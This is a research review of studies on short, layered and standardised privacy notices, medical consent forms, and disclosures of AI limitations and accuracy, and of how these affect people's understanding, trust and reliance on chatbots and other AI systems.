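One way to shorten a notice is to leave out what people already know. Gluck, Schaub and colleagues tested this in *How Short Is Too Short?*, using three online studies of privacy notices for fitness trackers. They removed the practices that a large majority of users already expected, hoping readers would notice the surprising ones. People sometimes became less aware of the removed practices, but no more aware of those that remained. Short notices did inform people, so the finding does not favor long ones. It suggests that below a certain length,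 further cuts remove information without drawing more attention to what is left. Similarly, a chatbot developer who deleted "can make mistakes" because users already know it could not count on them to pay more attention to the remaining warnings.

McDonald and colleagues concluded from their results that a layered notice "effectively hides information and reduces transparency" unless its writer can identify every topic that users care about and fit them all on one page. This condition is hard to meet for a privacy policy and harder for a chatbot, because which limitation matters depends on the user's question.

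### Standardised tables as a remedy

The most direct way to stop companies from choosing what a notice discloses is a standard format that requires an answer to every question on a fixed list, including the awkward ones. Privacy Finder's format required companies to state whether they telemarketed, while prose policies could cover the practice with a phrase such as "marketing purposes". Privacy Finder readers answered the telemarketing question correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for readers of prose policies.

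Kelley, Cesca and colleagues went further with a privacy "nutrition label", modelled on the panels on packaged food. Each row of the label was a type of information and each column was a use that a company might make of it. A dark red square meant that the company would use the information in that way, and a light blue one meant that it would not. Two more kinds of square marked uses that people could opt out of or opt into. According to Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, the researchers divided 764 people at random among five formats:

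| Format | Participants |
|---|---|
| Full label | 188 |
| Short table, without the rows that were entirely light blue | 167 |
| Short text | 169 |
| Full conventional policy | 162 |
| Layered policy | 78 |

The full label did best, followed by the short table and short text. The layered policies did no better than the full conventional ones. The labels improved accuracy, speed and enjoyment, but the researchers had paired the standardised formats with "consumer education", according to an earlier version's abstract, reproduced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label* reports that the team had not yet tested whether labels affected people's decisions to use a site.

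Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach to app labels. They asked 200 iPhone users 12 questions about the labels for the game Candy Crush and the payment app Venmo. Half used Apple's two-layer label, and the other half used a coloured grid that showed every category of data on one screen, with expandable subcategories. The grid cut the average number of wrong answers from 5.08 to 2.68 and the average time from about 11 minutes to about 8.5.

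The grid helped most when the right answer was that an app did not do something. About 90 per cent of people with Apple's label correctly found that Candy Crush collected location data for third-party advertising. Fewer than 40 per cent of them correctly found that Venmo did not, because they had to search the detailed label and notice that the item was missing. The grid marked the missing item with a grey square. The same problem affects limitation disclosures, because a user who sees no mention of children's doses can't tell whether the developer found no problem, never tested them, or put the result somewhere else.

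Even the grid had a hidden layer, which led to the same error. People had to expand a row to answer the location question about Candy Crush. Around 30 per cent got it wrong, and the recorded taps show that 18 of them, more than half, never expanded the row, even though it was on the screen and they had a direct question to answer.

Standardisation leaves other gaps. McDonald and colleagues found that Walmart and O'Reilly had identical opt-out practices, but 51 per cent of people answered the opt-out question correctly from Walmart's standardised report and 79 per cent from O'Reilly's, whose writer had added a prominent extra link at the end. Standardised notices also depend on which fields they include and how honestly someone fills them in. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that existing app labels may address only about half of typical users' privacy questions, and other studies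 that found the labels inaccurate.

### From understanding to decisions

Some researchers doubt that better wording changes anything. Ben-Shahar, who had co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, tested simplified notices with Chilton. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they expected a null result and feared that readers would distrust it, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

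In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) asked people sensitive questions in a sham survey on sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed all the usual recommendations, such as clear headings, concrete examples and active language, another followed none, and a control group saw a blank screen. The researchers report that simplification had "little or no effect" on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. The plainest version told respondents that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Chilton said that people were very pleased with the policy, and that those who saw the blank screen were satisfied too.

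Perhaps these respondents hardly read the notice, since they had come to answer a survey. But close reading does not always help. In two experiments, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed people excerpts from real privacy policies. Some excerpts described practices such as automated analysis of email explicitly, and others were so vague that courts had found some of them inadequate. Many people read closely, but those who saw explicit wording judged the policies no differently from those who saw vague wording. Both groups thought they had authorised the analysis of their email, and both found it creepy. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the wording, while lay people bring in their experience and existing beliefs.

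A more recent experiment found that wording can matter when people have a clear reason to get the decision right. In *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) paid participants to accept good privacy policies and reject bad ones. Slides by Spurlino, a member of the team, describe one version of the experiment. Participants are told that they care about five "red flags", each of which has a 50 per cent chance of being in a policy. A policy with two flags or fewer is good, so half of all policies are good. Participants earn a reward for accepting a good policy, nothing for accepting a bad one, and half the reward for rejecting either kind. The reward varies over 30 rounds, adding between zero and 10 percentage points to the chance of winning a cash prize.

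Because half of the policies are good, a participant's accuracy has a simple form:

- Accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of good policies accepted − share of bad policies accepted)

The part in brackets is a subtraction like good switches minus bad switches, so it measures discrimination. For example, someone who accepts 80 per cent of good policies and 30 per cent of bad ones is right 75 per cent of the time. Bucher and colleagues plot acceptance against the money at stake, and count a disclosure as clearer if people need less incentive to tell good policies from bad.

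Short, focused text substantially improved participants' decisions. Lengthening a notice with irrelevant details mainly led people to reject good policies, while lengthening it with wordy language led them to accept more bad ones. The corresponding errors with AI would be underreliance and overreliance, respectively.

The paid experiment is the closest that research on privacy notices comes to testing calibration, and its result is more encouraging than Ben-Shahar and Chilton's. The two results are compatible, because participants in the paid experiment had money at stake in each decision and knew exactly which five facts mattered to them. Few readers of a real notice are that motivated, and the company has to guess which facts they need or may prefer not to mention them. The Behavioural Insights Team's position lies in between. Its best-practice guide for businesses (2019) lists summary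 tables, shorter terms and simpler language under "techniques with mixed evidence".

### The defence of long statements

The evidence so far concerns only ordinary users. *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (Hintze, 2017) argues that other readers matter too. Hintze, a lawyer and former chief privacy counsel at Microsoft, contends that shortening privacy statements tailors them to consumers, the people least likely to read them. Like the Federal Trade Commission staff whom Cranor cites, he expects regulators and advocates to use the full text, along with journalists. These readers can ask hard questions, alert the public and hold companies accountable for bad practices.

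Hintze also thinks that writing a long statement benefits the organisation, because a company has to investigate what data it collects and what it does with them before it can describe its practices in full. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the statement. He does not defend bad writing, and he accepts that consumers often need more than a long statement, such as notices that appear when a company collects their data.

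Hintze expects low opening rates, so they do not refute his case. His case depends on the quality of the full text and on whether specialist readers exist and have the power to act. The same question about readers applies to AI records. On quality, the long policies in McDonald and colleagues' study included passages on marketing so indirect that readers had to piece the practice together from several sections. McDonald and colleagues point out that a company could still cite such a passage in court to show that it had disclosed the practice, even though the passage tells a careful reader little.

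If Hintze is right about the full layer, the short layer still needs its own justification. A regulator who reads page 31 of the chatbot's document may eventually force the developer to fix the problem with children's doses, but until then the parent has only the two sentences above the text box to rely on.

### Trust without feedback

Several of these experiments measured trust, but their ratings cannot show whether trust became better calibrated. In the mobile phone experiment, the summary table raised trust in the company without raising overall comprehension. In the pet insurance experiment, a summary with icons improved comprehension but lowered trust. Pop-up explanations with the same text also improved comprehension but left trust unchanged, so the Behavioural Insights Team suspected that the icons, one of which contained a pound sign, had lowered trust. Both companies were fictional,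 so they had no record of handling data against which to judge the ratings.

Real companies have such a record, but their customers seldom see it. Someone who gives an email address to a shop and later receives junk mail usually can't tell who passed the address on. People accept a privacy policy once and may never find out whether they were right to, so they have little chance to correct their trust through experience.

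Users who ask a chatbot many questions sometimes discover that an answer was wrong. This experience could teach them what a notice failed to, or mislead them. A parent who has checked ten answers about adults' medicines and found all ten correct has good reason to trust the chatbot on adults' doses, and may then trust it on children's doses too. Experiments on privacy notices cannot show whether a warning read at sign-up would still prevent this.

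## Randomised trials of shorter and layered medical consent forms

Volunteers for medical studies receive the whole consent form and can usually ask a nurse or doctor about it, so trials of these forms mostly test whether changing the text helps people understand it. Researchers have tried simpler forms since at least 1969, and their results still conflict.

### One study described in 21, 14 and 3 pages

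In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues shortened a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. For the 14-page medium version, they removed repetition, shortened sentences, replaced words such as "reimbursed" with "getting paid back", and put the risks in tables and the clinic visits on a timeline. The three-page short version followed the summary template in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 draft guidance. Each of 334 US adults read one randomly assigned version, imagined being a patient invited to join the trial, and answered 14 questions.

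| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood that chance decides the treatment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
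| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Readers of the medium form understood significantly more than readers of the long or short form, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. The medium form differed from the long one in length, vocabulary and layout, so the trial cannot show which change helped. The medium and short forms are easier to compare because both had plain wording, tables and timelines. Readers of the short form scored ten points lower than readers of the medium form, probably because of what the short form left out. They did about as well on the main risk and random assignment, which any summary would cover, but significantly worse on three other questions.

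The setting was artificial. The participants were not patients and had nothing to decide. Timers on each page encouraged them to read, but unlike volunteers who take a form home, they could not turn back a page or look at the form while answering questions. The team did not register its plan in advance, so outsiders cannot check the analysis against it.

The trial tested the three-page short form alone, without the full form behind it as the draft guidance proposes. The 69.3 per cent is therefore an estimate of what people would know if they all stopped at the summary. It doesn't show how well the two layers work together.

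### Feeling informed

Readers of the long form got about a third of the questions wrong, yet 96 of the 103 (93 per cent) felt well informed. Seventy-one could not name the drug's most common risk. Only seven people in the group felt less informed, so at least 64, or 62 per cent, felt well informed without knowing that risk.

One likely reason is that people don't notice what they have missed, such as a skipped paragraph on bleeding. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* cites the same objection to asking participants whether they have understood, since they may be unable to judge. Readers of the short form also felt just as well informed as readers of the long one, which had five times as many words.

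The same gap appears among people joining a real study. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012) posted forms for a long-running genetic study in rural Japan. People in nine neighbourhoods received an 11-page form, and people in eight others received a 5-page form. The researchers then questioned the 336 people who agreed to take part. The main analysis covers the 168 who reported reading at least half of their form. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with what they correctly recalled on any of the key points.

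A chatbot developer who asks users whether a notice was clear will therefore probably hear "yes" whether the notice is good or bad. To find out whether parents have understood the warning about children's doses, the developer has to ask them which doses the chatbot gets wrong.

### Whether a summary displaces the full form

Emanuel and colleagues criticise the draft guidance's summary template for its eighth-grade reading level. Their more serious objection is that people given a summary with a standard informed consent form (ICF) "routinely ignore the full-length ICF" before they agree. If so, adding a summary could leave people knowing less than if they had received only the full form.

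They appear to base this claim on Perrault and McCullock (2019), *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended*, which supports a narrower one. Perrault and McCullock wrote a 71-word consent text for an online study about preventing sexually transmitted diseases. All 429 participants went straight to the study, though they had the option to learn more about it and its ethical approval first. On average, they understood only about half of the consent text. Evans (2019) reports in *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?* that 83 per cent could not recall the risks and 77 per cent could not name the lead researcher, but only 14 per cent did not know that their answers would be anonymous.

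This was a low-risk questionnaire, and Perrault told Evans that the findings do not generalise to all research. No group received a full-length form without a summary, so the experiment shows that nobody opened an optional layer, but not that the summary caused anyone to read less.

Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013), in *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, tested layers on people deciding whether to join a real study, which compared ways of measuring blood pressure. Their web page listed common questions about the study. Behind most of them were a brief answer, then the wording of the approved paper information sheet, then further detail. The site recorded what each of 44 people opened:

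- 18 people (41 per cent) opened nothing.
- 18 people (41 per cent) read only brief answers.
- 8 people (18 per cent) reached the approved wording on at least one question, and 4 of them went on to the further detail.

The median time spent reading was 57 seconds. Half of the 44 participants opened the brief answer on risks and stayed long enough to read it, but only 7 did so for the approved wording on risks. Kirkby and colleagues describe an earlier study by Antoniou and colleagues that used a similar layered sheet for an online survey about twins. In that study, 88 per cent of people completed the survey without reading as much as a standard sheet contains.

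People who opened nothing still scored about 11 out of 15 on a test of understanding, the same as those who had used the layered page. Kirkby and colleagues suspect that they answered from general knowledge, since most people would guess that a medical study keeps records confidential. They suggest that a standard sheet may only need to draw attention to what people would not expect. The fitness-tracker studies in the previous section give some reason for caution, because leaving out what readers expected did not make them notice the rest. Still, the suggestion identifies the facts that most need to be in the short layer. For example, a parent would not know from general knowledge that a chatbot is good on adults' doses and poor on children's, and may well assume the opposite.

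Encouragement leads more people to open the second layer, but they still open only part of it. Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, gave 56 diabetes patients a two-page form for a biobank, a store of blood samples for future research. Patients read it on paper and then on a tablet with 16 "More information" buttons, which the researchers urged them to use. They pressed about five on average. When asked to highlight anything important in the extra material, 61 per cent highlighted nothing, and no sentence was important to a majority. This supports using the two-page form as a general summary. The sentences that did matter differed from patient to patient, so moving one more fact into the two-page form would not have served them all.

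To show displacement, a study needs to measure how much people read when there is no summary. The Japanese trial gives some idea of this. About a third of the people who joined had read none of the form they were sent by post, and the share was similar for the long form (35 per cent) and the short one (31 per cent). A summary cannot distract people from a form they would have ignored anyway, and it may be all that they read.

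The evidence on putting a summary before the full text is mixed. In the Behavioural Insights Team's mobile phone experiment, a summary table lowered scores on the points it omitted. But Relias Media's *Participants Retained Information Best From Highlighted Informed Consent Form* describes a trial in which people with asthma received one of five versions of a consent document: the original, a concise one, an interactive one, a reordered one, and one that put the important information at the top, as the US rules suggest. Those who saw the last version were more likely to answer questions correctly. The phone result was secondary and came from an invented purchase, so the question remains open.

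In a much larger trial, reported in *What is the impact on recruitment*, Miller, Hart and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,201 UK patients with inflammatory bowel disease to receive either a four-page leaflet or a single page ending with a link to the leaflet. Of those sent the single page, 17.8 per cent joined the study, compared with 15.9 per cent of those sent the leaflet, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not measure comprehension, and the host university accidentally deleted the data on how many people clicked the link.

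### Why the trials disagree

The largest trial of consent forms, *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017), found that shortening made no difference. It took place within START, an international study of when people with HIV should begin treatment. The trial randomly assigned 154 clinics to one form or the other, so that staff at a clinic would not mix the two, and analysed answers from 4,229 participants. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. Of participants given the concise form, 80.2 per cent correctly answered that it would be random, compared with 82 per cent of those given the standard form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the proportion answering correctly was less than one percentage point higher with the concise form, with a margin of error of roughly 4.5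 points. The median score on all the questions was 13 out of 16 in both groups.

Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues (2015), in *Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study*, instead found a large benefit from a shorter form. They gave 550 people in Thailand one of two forms for a study of how two substances interact in the body. With the new four-page form, 82.2 per cent of participants reached the pass mark of 80 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent with the original seven-page form.

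| Trial | Setting | Change from the longer form to the shorter one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stroke-drug form | Imagined study, no staff | 21 to 14 pages, much plainer wording | Comprehension up by 13.6 points |
| Thai drug-interaction form | Imagined study, form at hand during the test | 7 to 4 pages, new presentation, more of the required content | Share passing up by 21.8 points |
| START | Real study, discussion with staff | 5,927 to 1,821 words, slightly plainer wording | No difference |
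| Japanese genetic study | Real study, brief spoken explanation | 11 to 5 pages, same level of vocabulary | Few differences |

The successful rewrites changed more than length. The original Thai form lacked 6 of 21 required points, including how long participation would last, and the new one covered all 21 in fewer pages. Readers of the new form did better on 13 questions, 4 of them about points missing from the old form. In START, the concise form was about a third as long as the standard one, but its reading level fell only from grade 10.3 to 9.2 because sponsors and ethics committees worried about leaving things out. The Japanese team also cut about two thirds of the text, but deliberately kept the vocabulary constant. Comprehension hardly changed in these two real studies, which removed most of the words but changed little else.

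Conversation with staff may also have hidden a benefit of the better forms. If a nurse explains random assignment to everyone, even people given a poor form can understand it, so a better form adds less. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, a review of 54 attempts to improve consent. They expressed gains in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. Rewritten forms improved comprehension by 2.23 standard deviations in simulated studies and by 0.57 in real ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The gain was 2.60 when no member of the research team was present and 0.33 when one was.

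The larger figures are hard to take at face value. A gain of 2.23 standard deviations would put the average reader of a new form above almost 99 per cent of the old form's readers. The trials also varied so much that their average means little. The direction of the results is still informative, but real studies tend to have both staff and modest rewrites, so the review cannot separate the effects of the two. People who are ill may also read differently from people who are pretending to be ill.

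Chatbot users, like the participants in the imagined studies, have nobody there to explain what they are reading, so plain wording might help more in a chatbot than it did in START. But survey participants know they will be tested, while a parent with a feverish child is trying to get past the notice to an answer. The same rewriting would probably achieve less on a real chatbot than the US and Thai gains suggest.

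The Japanese trial also measured trust. More than 97 per cent of participants in each group considered the researchers trustworthy, so neither form could have raised trust much, and a drop would have been surprising among people who had just agreed to give their blood and DNA. Participants rated only one research team, so the ratings could not show whether their trust was calibrated.

### Discussion and explaining back

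Talking to people seems to work more reliably than rewriting the form. In Nishimura and colleagues' review, 3 of 6 trials of extended discussion found a significant improvement, compared with 9 of 22 trials of rewritten forms, and the discussion trials had much more consistent results. Their average gain is uncertain because the review reports it as 0.53 standard deviations in the abstract and 1.03 in the main text. In one of the six discussion trials, cancer patients who received an extra phone call from a nurse scored 83 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not.

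A conversation can also include a check of the listener's understanding. In teach-back, as *Teach-back* defines it, the listener explains the information in their own words, the educator corrects any misunderstanding, and they check again. This shows both people what the listener has understood, which is more reliable than asking "Do you feel informed?" *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, especially those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to improve patients' understanding the most.

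Staff often don't check whether participants understand. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 per cent of research staff reported that they confirm participants' understanding, mostly by asking whether they have any questions. The paper contrasts this with an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, which found that nobody confirmed understanding in nearly 83 per cent of them.

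Software can run a simpler check of understanding. *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (Beskow, Lin and colleagues, 2017) tested a traditional and a simplified form online with people across the United States, who each read one form and then took a quiz. Anyone who got an item wrong saw the relevant section again and answered another question on the same topic. The simplified form did no better than the traditional one among the least educated, whom the researchers had most expected it to help. The review and second question raised scores at every level of education, whichever form people had read.

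Beskow and Weinfurt report in *Exploring understanding of "understanding"* that, even after a second try, about a third of people did not understand every point that an expert panel had earlier agreed was necessary for valid consent. When the researchers showed the panel these results, many of the experts decided that people could enrol without understanding some of those points. "We all kinda backed down," one of them said. Some justified a low threshold by pointing out that biobanks carry little risk and that ethics boards protect participants in other ways.

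A chatbot developer could copy the quiz. Before answering a parent's first question about medicines, the chatbot could ask which patients' doses it tends to get wrong, and show the warning again after a wrong answer. None of these trials tested such a check on an AI system. The developer would have to decide what happens to parents who fail twice, and would have a commercial reason to let them use the chatbot anyway. Relying on other protections, as the panel did, is harder to justify for a chatbot, because no ethics board reviews its answer before the parent acts on it.

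Even a parent who passed would have to remember the warning. Most consent trials test people soon after they read the form, when they are making the one decision it is meant to inform. People forget later, often with mild consequences. *Potential research participants' use of information during the consent process* reports interviews with 13 patients in a surgical trial. They had made very little use of the information sheets after agreeing to take part, and some had forgotten they were still in the trial. They could rely on medical staff, whom they trusted highly, to look after them, but a parent using a chatbot has nobody in that role.

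## Experiments on what users are told before they use an AI system

Unlike most studies of privacy notices and consent forms, experiments on AI systems can compare what researchers tell people with how well the system performs. But researchers usually show participants the notice directly, so a notice linked below a chat window would probably have less effect than these results suggest.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer system

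For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, researchers in Germany asked 418 UK adults to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each prediction came with a picture of the skin lesion, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a score for how closely the picture resembled those the system had learned from, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. Everyone learned beforehand how accurate the system was overall. The rest of the introduction differed between five groups:

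- The no-example group saw no sample predictions.
- The good-example group saw two predictions in which the system was confident.
- The bad-example group saw two in which it was unsure.
- The both-examples group saw one of each.
- The limitation group saw one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

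For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated so strongly (0.93) that the researchers merged them. They measured calibration as the distance between a rating and a benchmark of the system's real performance, such as the share of the participant's 15 cases that the system got right. Participants never had to act on a prediction, so the study did not measure reliance.

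Trust ratings averaged 73 in the limitation group and 67 in the no-example group. The two groups also differed in calibration on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. The researchers count this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best. Whether people saw good or bad examples made no difference. On a general trust questionnaire after the task, the groups no longer differed once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as how readily people already trusted AI.

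The limitation itself probably did not make the difference. The limitation group had also seen two examples, so it should be compared with the both-examples group, and those two groups did not differ significantly. Higher trust after a warning is also odd. Perhaps the system's makers seemed candid, or perhaps any concrete example helped people make sense of the scores. Participants could hardly have used the demonstration anyway. They learned from it that another photograph of the same lesion might have produced a different score, but they saw only one photograph of each lesion and could not tell which scores were likely to change.

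The researchers also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. This result is weak because their statistical models of calibration over time did not produce usable estimates. Improvement would also have been surprising, since only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and participants never found out when the system had been wrong.

### Did the cases matter more than the introduction?

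The researchers sorted the cases into five sets of 15, and each participant saw one set. Which set participants saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust from case to case. The introduction they read explained only about 3 per cent more. The researchers concluded that the predictions people see matter more than what they read in advance.

Part of the 31 per cent is probably built into the measure, because each set also determined the accuracy against which trust was compared. Suppose that the system is right on 80 per cent of one set and 50 per cent of another, and that every participant ignores the cases and rates their trust at 70. Trust is then 10 points too low among those who saw the first set and 20 points too high among those who saw the second. The set would explain all the variation in calibration, even though the cases had not affected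 anyone's trust.

The raw trust ratings avoid this problem because they involve no benchmark. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 per cent, so by this comparison both had small effects of about the same size. Nearly 90 per cent of the variation had other sources, including people's general tendency to trust AI. The effect of the set suggests that participants noticed something about the quality of the predictions. But they never learned the diagnoses, so they can only have judged by what was on the screen, such as a confident melanoma score next to a low reliability score.

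### Warnings that apply to every answer

The most common notice on a chatbot is a single line saying that it can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that line with a series of cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. They showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only notice was the line at the bottom of the chat window, while the others went through the cards first.

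The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards based on a list of health-specific risks lowered it more than cards based on a general list. Explaining how language models work, and so why the risks arise, had no clear additional effect. None of the cards made people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. Confidence was rated 3.85 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In their comments, many participants said they would be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

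Zhou and colleagues see the cards as a way to correct excessive trust. Their strongest evidence is that, without cards, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most, and that the cards brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. However, the study measured knowledge with two quiz questions and did not compare trust with the chatbot's accuracy.

The cards may have made trust more specific. They reduced people's comfort with chatbots, relative to web search, for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but had no significant effect for companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle. However, the researchers analysed each use separately and did not test whether the effects differed between uses.

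Lowering trust in general achieves little, because trust can help as well as hurt accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more answered more accurately when the chatbot was right and less accurately when it was wrong. The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern.

Experiments that recorded behaviour mostly support this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle plausible but false answers, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, a one-line warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

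Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a slightly better result from a standing disclaimer that encouraged people to check the advice. Their 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, before and after seeing good or bad advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experiment also tested highlighting uncertain words and giving advice that only implied the answer. These measures could reduce overreliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions. There were just two questions of each kind, so the difference may be due more to the particular questions than to the type of task.

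### A full and a short disclosure about a chatbot tutor

The experiment that most resembles a tiered disclosure took place in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students a tutor built on GPT-4 to help with an assignment, which 199 of them completed. Before using the tutor, one group read its full system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot's behavior. Another group read a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, and a control group read an unrelated text. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. For half the students, the tutor also ended its answers with a reminder to check them.

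Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The question was hard and the tutor often misled them. Revising lowered their marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Neither the full nor the short disclosure affected the marks or the number of changes students made. However, those who had read the full prompt gained less confidence than the control group. They were also more likely to put the question to the tutor in their own words instead of pasting it in.

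The repeated reminder may have done more. Students who saw it lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who did not, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The tutor's advice on this question was so often poor that anything that made students ignore it would have protected their marks, so even a real effect would not show better judgement.

It isn't surprising that the disclosures had so little effect on marks, because neither the long version nor the short one included any information about the tutor's performance. Both described what the tutor was for and what it would refuse to do. When Bo, Kumar and colleagues asked students what else they would have liked to know, many wanted statistics on the tutor's accuracy or a list of the course material it covered.

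### Information that fits the decision

Performance information did help when people could use it to choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. After each decision, participants learned whether it was right and earned about 10 pence if it was. The set of systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

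With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw how accurate each system had been in testing. Every good system had a high test score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail outside the test. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good systems with certainty.

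In the table, the two accuracy columns follow from the design, and the last column gives what participants gained from seeing the test scores.

| Bad systems among the ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a random pick among those with high test scores | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

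Seeing the test scores led participants to delegate to better systems but did not change how often they delegated. With three bad systems among the ten, the odds of choosing a bad one fell by about 90 per cent. With six or nine, they fell by between 55 and 60 per cent. When nine were bad, three of the four systems with high test scores were bad, and participants would have done better to answer for themselves. Erlei and colleagues expected them to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, participants still delegated a third of their decisions when nine systems were bad.

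With full disclosure, people made the opposite error and delegated too little. The 30 people who received it each had ten systems to choose from, nine of them bad. They avoided the bad systems and got about three more decisions in ten right than people with no disclosure. But they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, although in every round they could identify and use a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. By making the other decisions themselves, they each got about five fewer right answers out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust, but they did not test these explanations. Seeing nine bad systems may also have put people off the tenth. The experiment cannot rule this out because it did not test full disclosure with fewer bad systems.

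In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested information meant to help people judge which of an AI system's answers to trust. They asked 272 people in the US to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and type of work. Most participants had help from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants did 10 practice rounds and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

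One group saw only the model's predictions. A second also read beforehand that the model was 80 per cent accurate. A third saw the model's confidence in each prediction. A fourth saw the model's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each prediction, together with the overall 80 per cent. The researchers calculated the figure for similar individuals by training another model to identify the kinds of people about whom the first model tended to be wrong.

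The table shows how often each group was right and compares its odds of following the model with those of people who saw only the predictions. Odds are the chance of following a prediction divided by the chance of not following it. The last two columns separate wrong predictions with a low figure, which should have made people cautious, from wrong predictions with a misleadingly high one.

| What participants received | Decisions right | Odds of following right predictions | Wrong predictions, low figure | Wrong predictions, high figure |
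|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Predictions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy, read beforehand | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in each prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the model when it was right, but no less willing to follow it when it was wrong. Figures for individual predictions worked better. People who saw them followed more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones that carried a low figure, and only the two groups that saw such figures did significantly better than people with no AI. But these groups also followed more of the wrong predictions that carried a high figure, because they could not know the figure was misleading.

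Behzad and colleagues deliberately gave half of the wrong predictions a misleading figure. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall these groups followed wrong predictions about as often as people who saw only the predictions. The forecast of the model's errors behind the figure for similar individuals was right only 66 per cent of the time, so a better forecast should help more. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ between groups, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have detected the benefit.

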